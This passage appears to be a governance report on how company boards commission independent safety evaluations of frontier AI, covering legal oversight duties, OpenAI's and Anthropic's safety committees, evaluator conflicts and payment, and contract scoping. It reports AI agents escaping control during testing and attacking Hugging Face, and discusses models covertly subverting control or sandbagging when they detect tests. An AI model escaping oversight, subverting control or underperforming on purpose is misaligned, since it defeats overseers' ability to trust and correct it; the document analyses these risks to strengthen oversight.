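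In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft had killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, that the audit committee focused on financial risks, and that management was not required to report safety problems to the board regularly. They also alleged that the directors treated the first crash as a public relations problem and accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe. The judge let the claims against the directors proceed on both sets of allegations, and the parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

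Model safety is plausibly as central to a frontier developer's business as food safety was to Blue Bell's, so a board with no committee or regular agenda item for it would be taking a legal risk. But the courts required a working system for reporting to the board, not outside tests. A committee that reads a quarterly summary from management might satisfy the law and still miss most of the important information about safety.

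The duty could even discourage a nervous director from asking for a test, because the board couldn't later claim it didn't know about a bad result. But skipping the test offers little protection, since a board that avoids information about its company's main risk begins to resemble Blue Bell's board.

### The powers of OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has unusually strong powers on paper. It was weaker when the board formed it in May 2024. Altman was a member, and its task was to make recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI (2024). Its current powers come from agreements made in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the for-profit OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside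 shareholders' interests.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit and has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Its chair can't sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and receives the information its members regularly get. On safety matters, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The terms that Delaware News (2025) published also let the committee halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

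These powers differ from an audit committee's in an odd way.

| Power | Audit committee under section 301 | OpenAI's committee under the 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Hire and dismiss the outside examiner | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Receive the examiner's reports directly | Yes | Not mentioned, though the chair gets what the company's board gets |
| Hire its own advisers | Yes | Not mentioned |
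| Get the money it needs | The company pays what the committee thinks appropriate | The company supplies resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles disputes |
| Stop a product | No | Yes |

OpenAI's committee can stop a release but has no express right to order a test to inform that decision. The memorandum refers to a September 2024 board resolution that lists the committee's powers, which may include this right. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, has asked OpenAI to publish the resolution. The coalition adds that OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what counts as a "safety and security" action, so outsiders can't tell how far the approval right extends.

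The memorandum may still offer a way to commission an evaluation. The company must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its models, tools and employees without charge, and the coalition estimates the nonprofit's stake in the company at close to $200 billion. On a generous reading, the nonprofit could hire an evaluator with its own money and require the company to give the evaluator access. If the company objected, the nonprofit's board would make the final decision, but nine of its eleven members also sit on the company's board, according to the advocacy project *OpenAI Report Card*.

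The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally requested delays to two model releases, and that nobody had resisted. But its members are part-time, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any dedicated staff to help them oversee the company.

That month Paul Christiano joined the committee. He founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and has worked on testing frontier models at CAISI. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, and in his government job he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." His appointment gives the committee expertise, but one part-time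 director can't do the work of a technical staff.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have given the committee a role in its newest outside evaluations. ITPro's account of the November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire describes what the four will examine but doesn't mention any board committee choosing them or receiving their reports.

### California's suit against OpenAI

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and the attack raised doubts about what information reached the committee. According to the coalition Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to an evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The coalition doesn't know whether anyone told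 the committee about these earlier problems.

California sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that they had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming strict control and constant oversight. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the L.A. Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

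The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are incidents the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. California wants a court to order changes, take any profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation.

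OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was reported.

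California is suing under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, so the case doesn't directly test the Delaware duty of oversight. But as at Blue Bell, staff allegedly saw warnings that may never have reached a director. An evaluator who could have called the committee's chair in June might have changed that, although the directors might not have interpreted the warnings any better than OpenAI's engineers did.

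### Anthropic and the other signatories

Anthropic relies more on who appoints its directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), so it influences the company through the directors it picks. It is meant to have five trustees (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). In October 2026 it added the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

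Anthropic's board has a two-member safety and risk committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard on the company's October filing to sell shares to the public. The members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists both among the directors elected by the trust, which is a good sign for their independence. But two people with other responsibilities make a small committee for this work, and if one is unavailable, the other has no one else on the committee to consult. The Reuters report doesn't describe the committee's powers.

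The trust's control of the board may also be weaker than it appears. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a secondhand account, reports that the seventh and potentially deciding director needs the consent of a nominating committee that the founders are likely to control. The company's president, Daniela Amodei, is to sit on that committee. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

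If Anthropic listed on a stock market, section 301 would give its audit committee a legal right to hire and pay the financial auditor. Its safety committee would have only the rights the board chose to give it.

The other signatories have older boards designed for other risks. Meta has the closest precedent. Its 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, required the company, then called Facebook, to create an independent privacy committee of its board. An outside assessor reports to that committee every quarter and must do its own fact-finding instead of relying mainly on management's assertions. Meta could use the same arrangement for AI safety with few changes.

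Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed in 2025 to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance as part of a settlement with shareholders over antitrust problems. Nvidia's board had the three usual committees that year, for audit, pay and nominations. A safety committee for xAI would belong to the board of SpaceX, which also oversees rockets and satellites. SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, so the Delaware cases don't bind its directors.

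### How internal audit could help

After an outside evaluator's contract ends, somebody has to check whether the company fixed the problems the evaluator found. An internal audit team could do this. Such teams, which are common in listed companies and banks, check whether a company's controls work and report to the board as well as to senior management. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how a developer could set one up.

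Audits can be done at three levels. A model-level audit might check whether a test for dangerous capabilities measures what it is meant to. A system-level audit examines the controls around the model, such as access limits, logs and monitoring. A governance-level audit checks who can approve a release, who can override a safety objection, and whether warnings reach the people who should get them.

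Model-level evaluations give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheaper and stay valid longer. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit of a model's safeguards could miss two or three releases. A safety committee could have internal audit check the reporting lines once a year and have outside evaluators test the model around each major release.

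Internal auditors could also tell the committee what to commission, because they work inside the company and could find problems the directors might otherwise never know to ask about. For example, if they found that a monitoring system wasn't running during a fifth of the company's internal tests, the committee could hire an evaluator to examine what the models did in those tests.

But internal auditors are company employees, and their pay and careers may depend on the executives whose work they check. Gomez and colleagues suggest that an in-house chief audit executive could lead a mix of staff and outside specialists. Staff could handle the most sensitive material, while the specialists add skills and some independence. The arrangement would be safer if the board committee, not the chief executive, hired and dismissed the chief audit executive. The proposal is carefully designed but doesn't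 include a trial at a developer, so its benefits for AI safety are still a reasonable guess based on other industries.

### A model charter clause

A board could give its safety committee these powers with a clause like the following.

1. The Committee may commission any evaluation or audit of the Company's models, safeguards or safety practices, before or after release. It does not need the consent of management.
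2. The Committee alone hires, pays and dismisses the evaluators it commissions. Management may not end or change their contracts.
3. The Board sets a yearly budget for this work, and the Committee's chair may sign contracts up to that amount. If the Committee asks for more, the Company pays unless a majority of the independent directors refuses within five working days and records its reasons.
4. Management gives evaluators the models, records, computing power and staff time that the Committee specifies, within five working days. The head of security may set conditions for protecting confidential material but may not refuse access. If management believes that a request is unlawful or unsafe, it tells the Committee why in writing, and the Committee decides what to do within the law.
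5. Evaluators send each draft and final report to every member of the Committee no later than they send it to management.
6. The Committee meets its evaluators and the head of internal audit without management at least once a quarter. Any of them may contact the chair at any time, and the chair may call a meeting on 24 hours' notice.
7. The Committee may hire technical and legal advisers who do no other work for the Company. It also appoints and dismisses the head of internal audit.
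8. Any employee may speak to the Committee or its evaluators in confidence. The Company may not punish an employee for doing so.
9. The Board may change this clause only with the agreement of a majority of the independent directors.

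## Choosing the evaluator and arranging payment

A committee hiring an evaluator usually knows less about the candidates than management does. It can partly make up for this by first listing the skills the job needs, then looking for candidates, checking their independence, settling how to pay, and writing down its reasons. If it starts with candidates instead, the list of skills tends to describe the evaluator management already uses.

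### Skills and candidates

The skills an evaluator needs depend on why the committee wants an outsider. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) gives three reasons: an outsider can confirm a company's safety claims, use its own test method, or supply expertise the company lacks. An auditor has the skills to confirm that staff followed a procedure, but attacking a model takes those of a hacker or a virologist. Desai similarly distinguishes technical evaluators from assurance professionals, and adds that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

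Some tests are too demanding for almost all outside evaluators to run. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, its researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company asked outside assessors to review this work instead of repeating it, because few organisations have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. The reviewers' advice led to changes in the final procedure. But reviewing an experiment gives weaker evidence than running a second one, so a committee that wants a second experiment must find an evaluator able to run it and pay for the computing power.

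The list of qualifications should contain criteria the committee can check. For example, "has found a flaw in an AI agent that the developer later confirmed" is much harder to satisfy than "expertise in cybersecurity," which almost anyone could claim. The committee can also ask each candidate for a past report whose findings were unwelcome to the client.

Another useful requirement is a private set of test questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, keeps some tasks entirely private and compares a model's results on those with its results on the shared tasks. If the model does much better on the shared tasks, the developer may have trained on them, deliberately or not. SecureBio also gives developers only summary scores, so they can't work on individual questions.

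A committee will have few evaluators to choose from. The chief executive of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes outside checks on AI companies, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the field has a few dozen organisations. Only some of those will know any given subject. The committee can widen the search to universities and public bodies. It can also let one evaluator bring in specialists from another, which Brundage and colleagues recommend when no single organisation has all the skills. The committee's own technical adviser should run the search and find at least one candidate that management didn't suggest.

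### Rules for financial auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave audit committees the power to hire the auditor. Sections 201 to 206 of the Act also set rules on who may be the auditor, and some of these rules suit AI evaluators better than others.

Section 201 bars an audit firm from selling certain other services to a company it audits, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal audit, management functions, investment banking and legal services. Under section 202, the audit committee must approve in advance almost any other service the auditor sells to the company. These rules keep auditors from checking their own work, and they make it harder for a larger contract with the same company to influence the audit.

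Both rules would work well for AI. A firm that designed a developer's safeguards shouldn't test them, and a committee loses little by requiring its approval for other contracts. Anthropic's first embedded assessment would have been a hard case for these rules because in September 2026 the company chose Accenture, a consulting firm that also works with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools. According to NPR, the companies didn't mention the potential conflict in their press releases.

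Section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the partner who leads an audit, and the partner who reviews it, to step aside after five consecutive years. Five years is too long for this field. At one major model about every 110 days, the estimate that Gomez and colleagues cite, the same person could lead tests of 16 models before leaving. A two-year limit would still allow six. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) supports rotation to reduce familiarity bias and the risk that the company captures the evaluator. The drawbacks are that each new leader has to learn the developer's systems and that a small evaluator may have only two people able to lead.

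Koivula and Tlaie go further and would replace the whole organisation after a set period, as UK rules require for listed companies' auditors. That seems premature for AI. If only three organisations can do a certain test well, excluding the one that has just done it leaves two, and either may be busy. Gujarat's auditors also had to rotate, and many still reported false readings.

Section 204 requires the auditor to tell the committee about the most important accounting policies, the alternative treatments it discussed with management, and which one it preferred. An AI evaluator could do the same with little effort. If management argued that a partly successful attack should count as a failure, for example, the committee would hear both interpretations. (Section 205 only amends definitions in an older law.)

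Under the cooling-off rule in Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or another top finance officer worked at the firm and took part in the company's audit within the previous year. The rule covers only a few senior people, and only when they move from auditor to client. In AI, the people whose job changes could create conflicts of interest are often researchers, and they move in both directions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want cooling-off periods in both directions, along with mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor.

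A strict conflict-of-interest rule could leave some tests without qualified staff. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a UK consultancy that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies. A long ban on evaluators taking jobs at developers afterwards could also deter good recruits. Keeping a conflicted person off one evaluation makes more sense than disqualifying the whole evaluation organisation.

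SEC regulations also bar a financial auditor's firm, the people on the audit and their immediate families from owning the client's shares, and they bar fees that depend on the result. The ban on result-based fees doesn't disadvantage an honest evaluator. The ban on shares is harder to apply because, as Koivula and Tlaie note, people who leave an AI company often can't sell their shares for some time. These people can still explain how the company's systems work, but somebody without shares should decide the findings.

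### The AEF-1 standard

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published a standard written by AI evaluators, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The standard's first-named author, Conrad Stosz, chairs the Forum and works for Transluce, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with a report. Several organisations have adopted the standard voluntarily.

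SecureBio helped to write AEF-1 and explains how it applies each of the five parts:

1. **Access and resources.** SecureBio asks for a model as close as possible to the version customers will get, and for another without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it received, and says so if the access was too limited to judge a risk.
2. **Conflicts of interest.** It accepts no money that depends on the results, lets no developer control its research, and discloses its funding and other conflicts.
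3. **Analytic autonomy.** It chooses its methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication so that they can point out confidential business information.
4. **Transparent methods and results.** It reports which tests it ran, with which tools and settings, what the results were and how long it had the model.
5. **Sensitive information.** It withholds details that could help someone cause harm, along with protected intellectual property. A developer can't use this to hide bad results, and SecureBio indicates whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

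It is easy to check how much time an evaluator was given, and developers don't always give enough. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before the public release, but SecureBio got four. SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its assessment. Readers could compare the four days with the standard's 20, although the standard didn't get SecureBio more time.

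The part on conflicts gets the most criticism. Section 2.2 sets one condition on control: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Section 2.4 requires that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". It then lists specific conflicts, including shareholdings, and staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor while working on the evaluation.

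In the critical blog post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the question about simultaneous employment leaves out former jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one member of the team was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer to the question was still "No", which was correct. Another METR researcher contributed to a report evaluating OpenAI soon after leaving the company, and the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention this.

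The gap is real, although the general duty to disclose conflicts in section 2.4 would plausibly cover a pending job. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures page for the job discussions, so METR evidently didn't conceal them. But a committee member who skims the checklist will see the "No" and may not read further. Medical and scientific journals deal with this by asking about the recent past. *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

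Bak-Coleman's second objection concerns competitors. Section 2.2 rules out control by the developer under test, but not by a rival. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now an assessor for OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't stop the assessment. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but a committee should still ask about the investment, since a rival's money could make an evaluator too harsh as easily as the client's could make it too lenient. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let experts with ties to a competitor join the discussion of a guideline but not vote on recommendations relevant to those ties.

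The AI Evaluator Forum has since proposed stricter conditions for embedded work. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), its open letter with more than 100 signatories, states that no frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluator. This condition applies to the client's rivals as well as the client, but probably doesn't prohibit a minority investment like Anthropic's. The letter also rules out other significant business with frontier AI companies, a condition Accenture would have trouble meeting.

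A safety committee could take the best of these rules and use the following tests:

- The evaluator didn't design or advise on what it will test, and it sells the developer nothing else of significant value.
- Nobody who decides the findings owns shares or options in the developer or a direct competitor.
- Every team member lists jobs, consulting, investments and close personal ties involving AI developers over the past four years.
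- Nobody on the team discusses a job with the developer during the evaluation, and its leader doesn't take one for a year afterwards.
- The person leading the work changes at least every two years.
- The developer provides no more than 15% of the evaluator's income, counting free services.

The 15% threshold comes from the international ethics code for accountants, which requires an outside review of the audit if a listed client has provided more than that share of a firm's fees for two years in a row. Many small evaluators would exceed it at first, because one contract can be a large part of a small budget. The committee can allow an exception if it records the exception and reviews it the next year.

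### Ways to pay

No payment model removes every source of pressure, and most of them simply move it.

| Model | What it fixes | What it costs | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management pays | Skilled people can start quickly | Executives can reward a mild report with the next contract | OpenAI, for assessors that accept payment; Anthropic, for Accenture |
| Safety committee pays | Executives no longer control the reward | Directors need time and advice, and the money is still the developer's | Listed companies, for financial audits |
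| Costs only | The evaluator has no profit to protect | Salaries are costs, so it may still need the next contract | SecureBio, for some clients |
| No fee | The evaluator has no payment to lose | Donors or taxpayers pay, and they have their own priorities | METR; SecureBio, for other clients |
| Free computing credits | A small evaluator can run large tests | It depends on the developer's goodwill | METR receives free use; OpenAI offers credits |
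| Pooled industry fund | No single developer picks or pays the evaluator | Rivals must agree on rules and keep contributing | A proposal so far |
| Third body assigns the evaluator | The developer can't shop around | The body may choose slowly or badly | The Gujarat experiment; a proposal in AI |
| Government tests | The evaluator has no commercial tie | Staff are limited and politicians can interfere | The US and UK; the EU has rules for appointing experts |

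OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or with API credits, which let them use its models for free, though some decline. OpenAI says that no payment ever depends on the results, and most of the field now accepts that rule. But the rule covers only the current contract, so it doesn't protect an evaluator that hopes for another contract from pressure to please the developer.

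Anthropic also pays Accenture directly. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic said it would do so because of the "importance and urgency" of the work, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

If the safety committee pays instead, an executive can no longer offer the next contract as a reward. The committee can further weaken the evaluator's incentive to please its client by offering a fixed term that can't be renewed. For example, it could hire an evaluator for four tests over two years, with early termination only for misconduct, and be required to use a different evaluator for the following two years. This arrangement also fixes the developer's costs, but a committee that chose badly would have a mediocre evaluator for two years.

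An evaluator that charges only for its costs can still depend on the developer's money. If a $400,000 contract pays two researchers' salaries for a year, losing it means finding other money or letting them go. Charging only for costs therefore works best for an evaluator with enough other funding to turn a contract down. SecureBio asks some for-profit firms to cover the costs of running an assessment, takes no money for others, and discloses which applies in each public report.

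METR declines cash from AI companies and their employees. According to CNBC, it took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the attack on Hugging Face. However, it gets free use of companies' products and needs their permission to test unreleased models. METR has disclosed that these benefits "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reports. It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and that some people on its projects have close personal relationships with people at the companies. METR recently adopted a policy of weighing such ties against the skills a project needs.

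This disclosure is unusually frank, but a reader can't tell from it how much a friendship affected a finding. A committee can more easily solve the problem of free computing by buying the evaluator a fixed amount of use and writing it into the contract, so that no executive can reduce it halfway through the evaluation.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the largest AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels they considered ($19 billion to $100 billion). An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors cooperate.

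The fund would remove the direct financial tie between a developer and its evaluator, but the industry as a whole would still be paying. If contributions were voluntary, a company could leave the fund after a bad report. One board can't set up the fund alone, but it could offer its developer's share of the money to help start it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims now rely entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies select. This omits government testing but fairly describes most paid evaluation work.

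A committee could adopt part of third-party assignment without waiting for a new institution, by approving three qualified evaluators for the year and choosing one by lot before each test. Management then couldn't steer a worrying model to the most lenient of the three. Management could still influence which evaluators are listed, so the committee's adviser should draw up the list.

Governments already test some models without charging. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission evaluates general-purpose models and selects independent experts, and how companies must give access. But a developer's board can't order a government test, and a public body can decline a request or choose to test something else.

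Government evaluators also answer to superiors. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, describes how officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently the new name of CAISI, were asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. The request doesn't show that anyone changed a finding, but a committee that relies on a government test should ask who saw the draft, as it would with a private firm.

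For most boards, the best option now is probably to have a committee pay the evaluator a fixed fee that covers computing, and to use a free government test as a second source of evidence where one is available. A pooled fund that chose the evaluator would be better if enough companies joined.

### Where evaluators get the rest of their money

An evaluator with other income can more easily refuse a developer's terms. According to CNBC, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That is about five times the $13.6 million it received in contributions in all of 2024, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because commitments may be paid over several years. Even so, METR could now lose a large client's goodwill without running out of money.

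Few evaluators are likely to be in that position, and METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Under the pooled-fund proposal, one company at the top of the range would contribute $50 million a year, nearly four times what METR received in 2024. That much money could build up the field quickly, but whoever controlled it could also decide which evaluators survived.

Donations can also create conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's members have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires and their foundations, and that AEF-1 doesn't require an evaluator to disclose its donors' stakes in AI companies. A donor who owns $100 million of a developer's shares has more to lose from a damaging report than most executives do. The committee should therefore ask the evaluator which donors provide more than, say, 10% of its budget, and whether they hold shares in the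 developer or its rivals. If a donor insists on anonymity, the committee has to decide how much that matters.

### Choosing between three bidders

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI agent that can write and run programs. The developer's safety committee wants to know whether an attacker could use the agent to break into a company's network. It asks for bids from three organisations (all fictional): Northgate, a large consultancy; Larkfield, a small specialist company; and Tern, a nonprofit. Northgate and Larkfield would each charge $600,000, and Tern would charge $400,000 to cover its costs.

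| | Northgate | Larkfield | Tern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of income from the developer now | 0.4% | 38% | 6%, all in free computing |
| Share with this contract | 0.4% | 46% | 13% |
| Other services sold to or with the developer | Sells the developer's models to businesses, worth $30 million a year | None | None |
| Shares in the developer | None | Lead tester owns $400,000 worth | None on the team, but a donor of 20% of the budget owns some |
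| Staff moves | None | One of six testers left the developer seven months ago | One of five testers is discussing a job there |
| Competence | Strong on company controls; no tests of frontier models | 11 such tests, with serious flaws found in 5 | 6 such tests, with serious flaws found in 2 |

The committee rejects Northgate on competence alone, because it hasn't done this kind of test before. The sales arrangement would have been a second reason. It is worth 50 times the evaluation fee, and the partner who runs it will care a great deal about keeping the developer happy. A director who looked only at the share of income from the developer would choose Northgate, because its share is the lowest.

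Larkfield has the most experience. It could take the lead tester and the recent leaver off the job, which would leave four people with no known ties. But it can't quickly reduce its dependence on the developer, which would supply almost half its income. If the developer left, Larkfield would probably have to lay off staff, and everyone on the team would know that.

Tern's problems are easier to solve. The committee requires Tern to replace the tester who is discussing a job, and Tern brings in a university researcher. The committee pays Tern's costs from its own budget and guarantees the computing in the contract. Tern confirms in writing that the donor has no say in its research or reports, and agrees to disclose the donor's shares. The 13% share is slightly below the committee's limit.

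One director still prefers Larkfield because it has found serious flaws in 45% of its 11 tests, and Tern in only 33% of its 6. With so few tests, the gap could easily be luck, or Larkfield may have tested weaker models. The committee chooses Tern by a majority. If Tern had found nothing in any of its tests, the committee should probably have chosen Larkfield, since an independent evaluator that misses serious flaws is little help.

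The committee records its choice in one or two pages before the work begins. The record names the three candidates and who proposed each (management proposed Larkfield), lists each conflict and what the committee did about it, explains the choice, and includes the dissenting director's view. After five or six such choices, the directors can use the records to count how often they picked management's preferred evaluator.

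## Setting the scope and the terms of the contract

Once the committee has chosen an evaluator, the two have to agree on what the evaluator will test, what it may see and what happens to its findings. Management's lawyers will often write the first draft of the contract. If the committee sees only the final version, the lawyers will already have settled most of these points.

### From a worry to a testable claim

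Directors tend to start with a worry that no test can settle, such as "could criminals use this?" The committee has to turn that worry into what OpenAI calls a safety claim, a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) explains that a good claim states the risks it covers, when it holds, its assumptions and its limits. Developers combine such claims into a safety case, an argument that they are managing the risks of an activity adequately.

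In a fictional example, a safety committee hires a nonprofit called Tern to test an AI agent that can write and run programs. Management's draft contract asks Tern to "assess whether the agent's safeguards against cyber misuse are adequate". Tern could fulfil that by attacking the chat window for a week, and management could describe almost any result as adequate. The committee's technical adviser replaces the sentence with a more specific one.

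| Part of the scope | What the committee and Tern agree |
|---|---|
| Claim | A person with ordinary IT skills can't use the agent to take over an administrator's account on a medium-sized company's network |
| Model version | The release candidate of 1 March, both with the safeguards customers will get and without them. Management reports any later change, and Tern decides whether to repeat tests |
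| Conditions of use | An isolated copy of a 40-machine network. The agent may work for up to eight hours per attempt, and the attacker may spread the task over several accounts |
| Evidence | Four testers look for attacks for 20 working days, then make 300 separate attempts with the best methods they found. Tern keeps complete logs |
| Result that counts against the claim | One takeover in the 300 attempts with the safeguards on |

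If none of 300 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate is probably below 1%. After 50 failed attempts it could still be almost 6%, so a contract for 50 would be cheaper but might not answer the committee's question. The committee should agree on the last row before testing starts, because after a takeover management can find a reason not to count the takeover, such as the tester being unusually skilled.

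An evaluator asked to test a precise claim may assess it correctly and miss a different problem. Tern's contract therefore leaves a fifth of the testers' time for whatever they think is most worth examining. OpenAI has accepted something similar with METR. According to terms quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, METR would set its own priorities within the limits of one training run and the access the two organizations agree on.

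Apollo Research's work at OpenAI is built around four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer's efforts to align or control it. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. One clear incident would refute the claim about internal use. The claim about strong tests is harder to settle because it depends on what counts as strong, so a committee should have the contract describe the tests.

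### What different kinds of access can show

The claim determines what access the evaluator needs. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into use of the model, information about it, and time. They argue that better access reduces false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous capability. At the lowest of their three levels, the evaluator uses the model as a customer would ("black-box" access) and gets minimal information. At the middle level, it gets a partial view of the model's inner workings ("grey-box") and substantial information. At the highest, it gets a full view ("white-box") and comprehensive information.

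| Access | What the evaluator can find out | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Normal interface only | Whether this team could make an attack work | What the model could do if somebody got around its safeguards |
| A version without safeguards | Which dangerous tasks the model can do at all | Whether the safeguards would stop a real attacker |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether it appears to have noticed the test or held back | Whether the text reflects everything that drives the behavior |
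| Training records and earlier versions | Whether training rewarded bad behavior, and when it began | How the model behaves in everyday use |
| Records of internal use and monitoring | What models did in real work, and whether alarms went off | What the records failed to capture |
| Staff interviews | Where to look, and whether people follow the written procedures | Whether a statement is true, until other evidence confirms it |

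Answering Tern's question about outside attackers requires the first two kinds of access, and the third would help. The first two would be of little use if the committee were worried about how the agent behaves with the developer's own staff.

Developers have already given outsiders some of this access. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI let cybersecurity and biology testers use versions with and without safeguards, and let several other organisations read the model's reasoning. OpenAI said the reasoning could reveal sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly because it has detected a test.

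Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that isn't enough. A model can cause serious harm inside the company long before release. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded work. But the attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents that OpenAI was still testing internally, supports the first reason.

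Access to records is of limited use if the evaluator lacks the people and time to read them. Three outside researchers investigated that attack and had six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. A contract should therefore specify which records the evaluator may see, how many people it may bring, and for how many days.

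Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit can give. The levels run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous checking meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They suggest AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. If the committee puts the intended level in the contract, management will find it harder to present a six-week review as continuous oversight.

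### Four assessments at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations. They focus on alignment (whether models behave as the developer intends) and on safeguards during training and internal use.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time and access |
|---|---|---|
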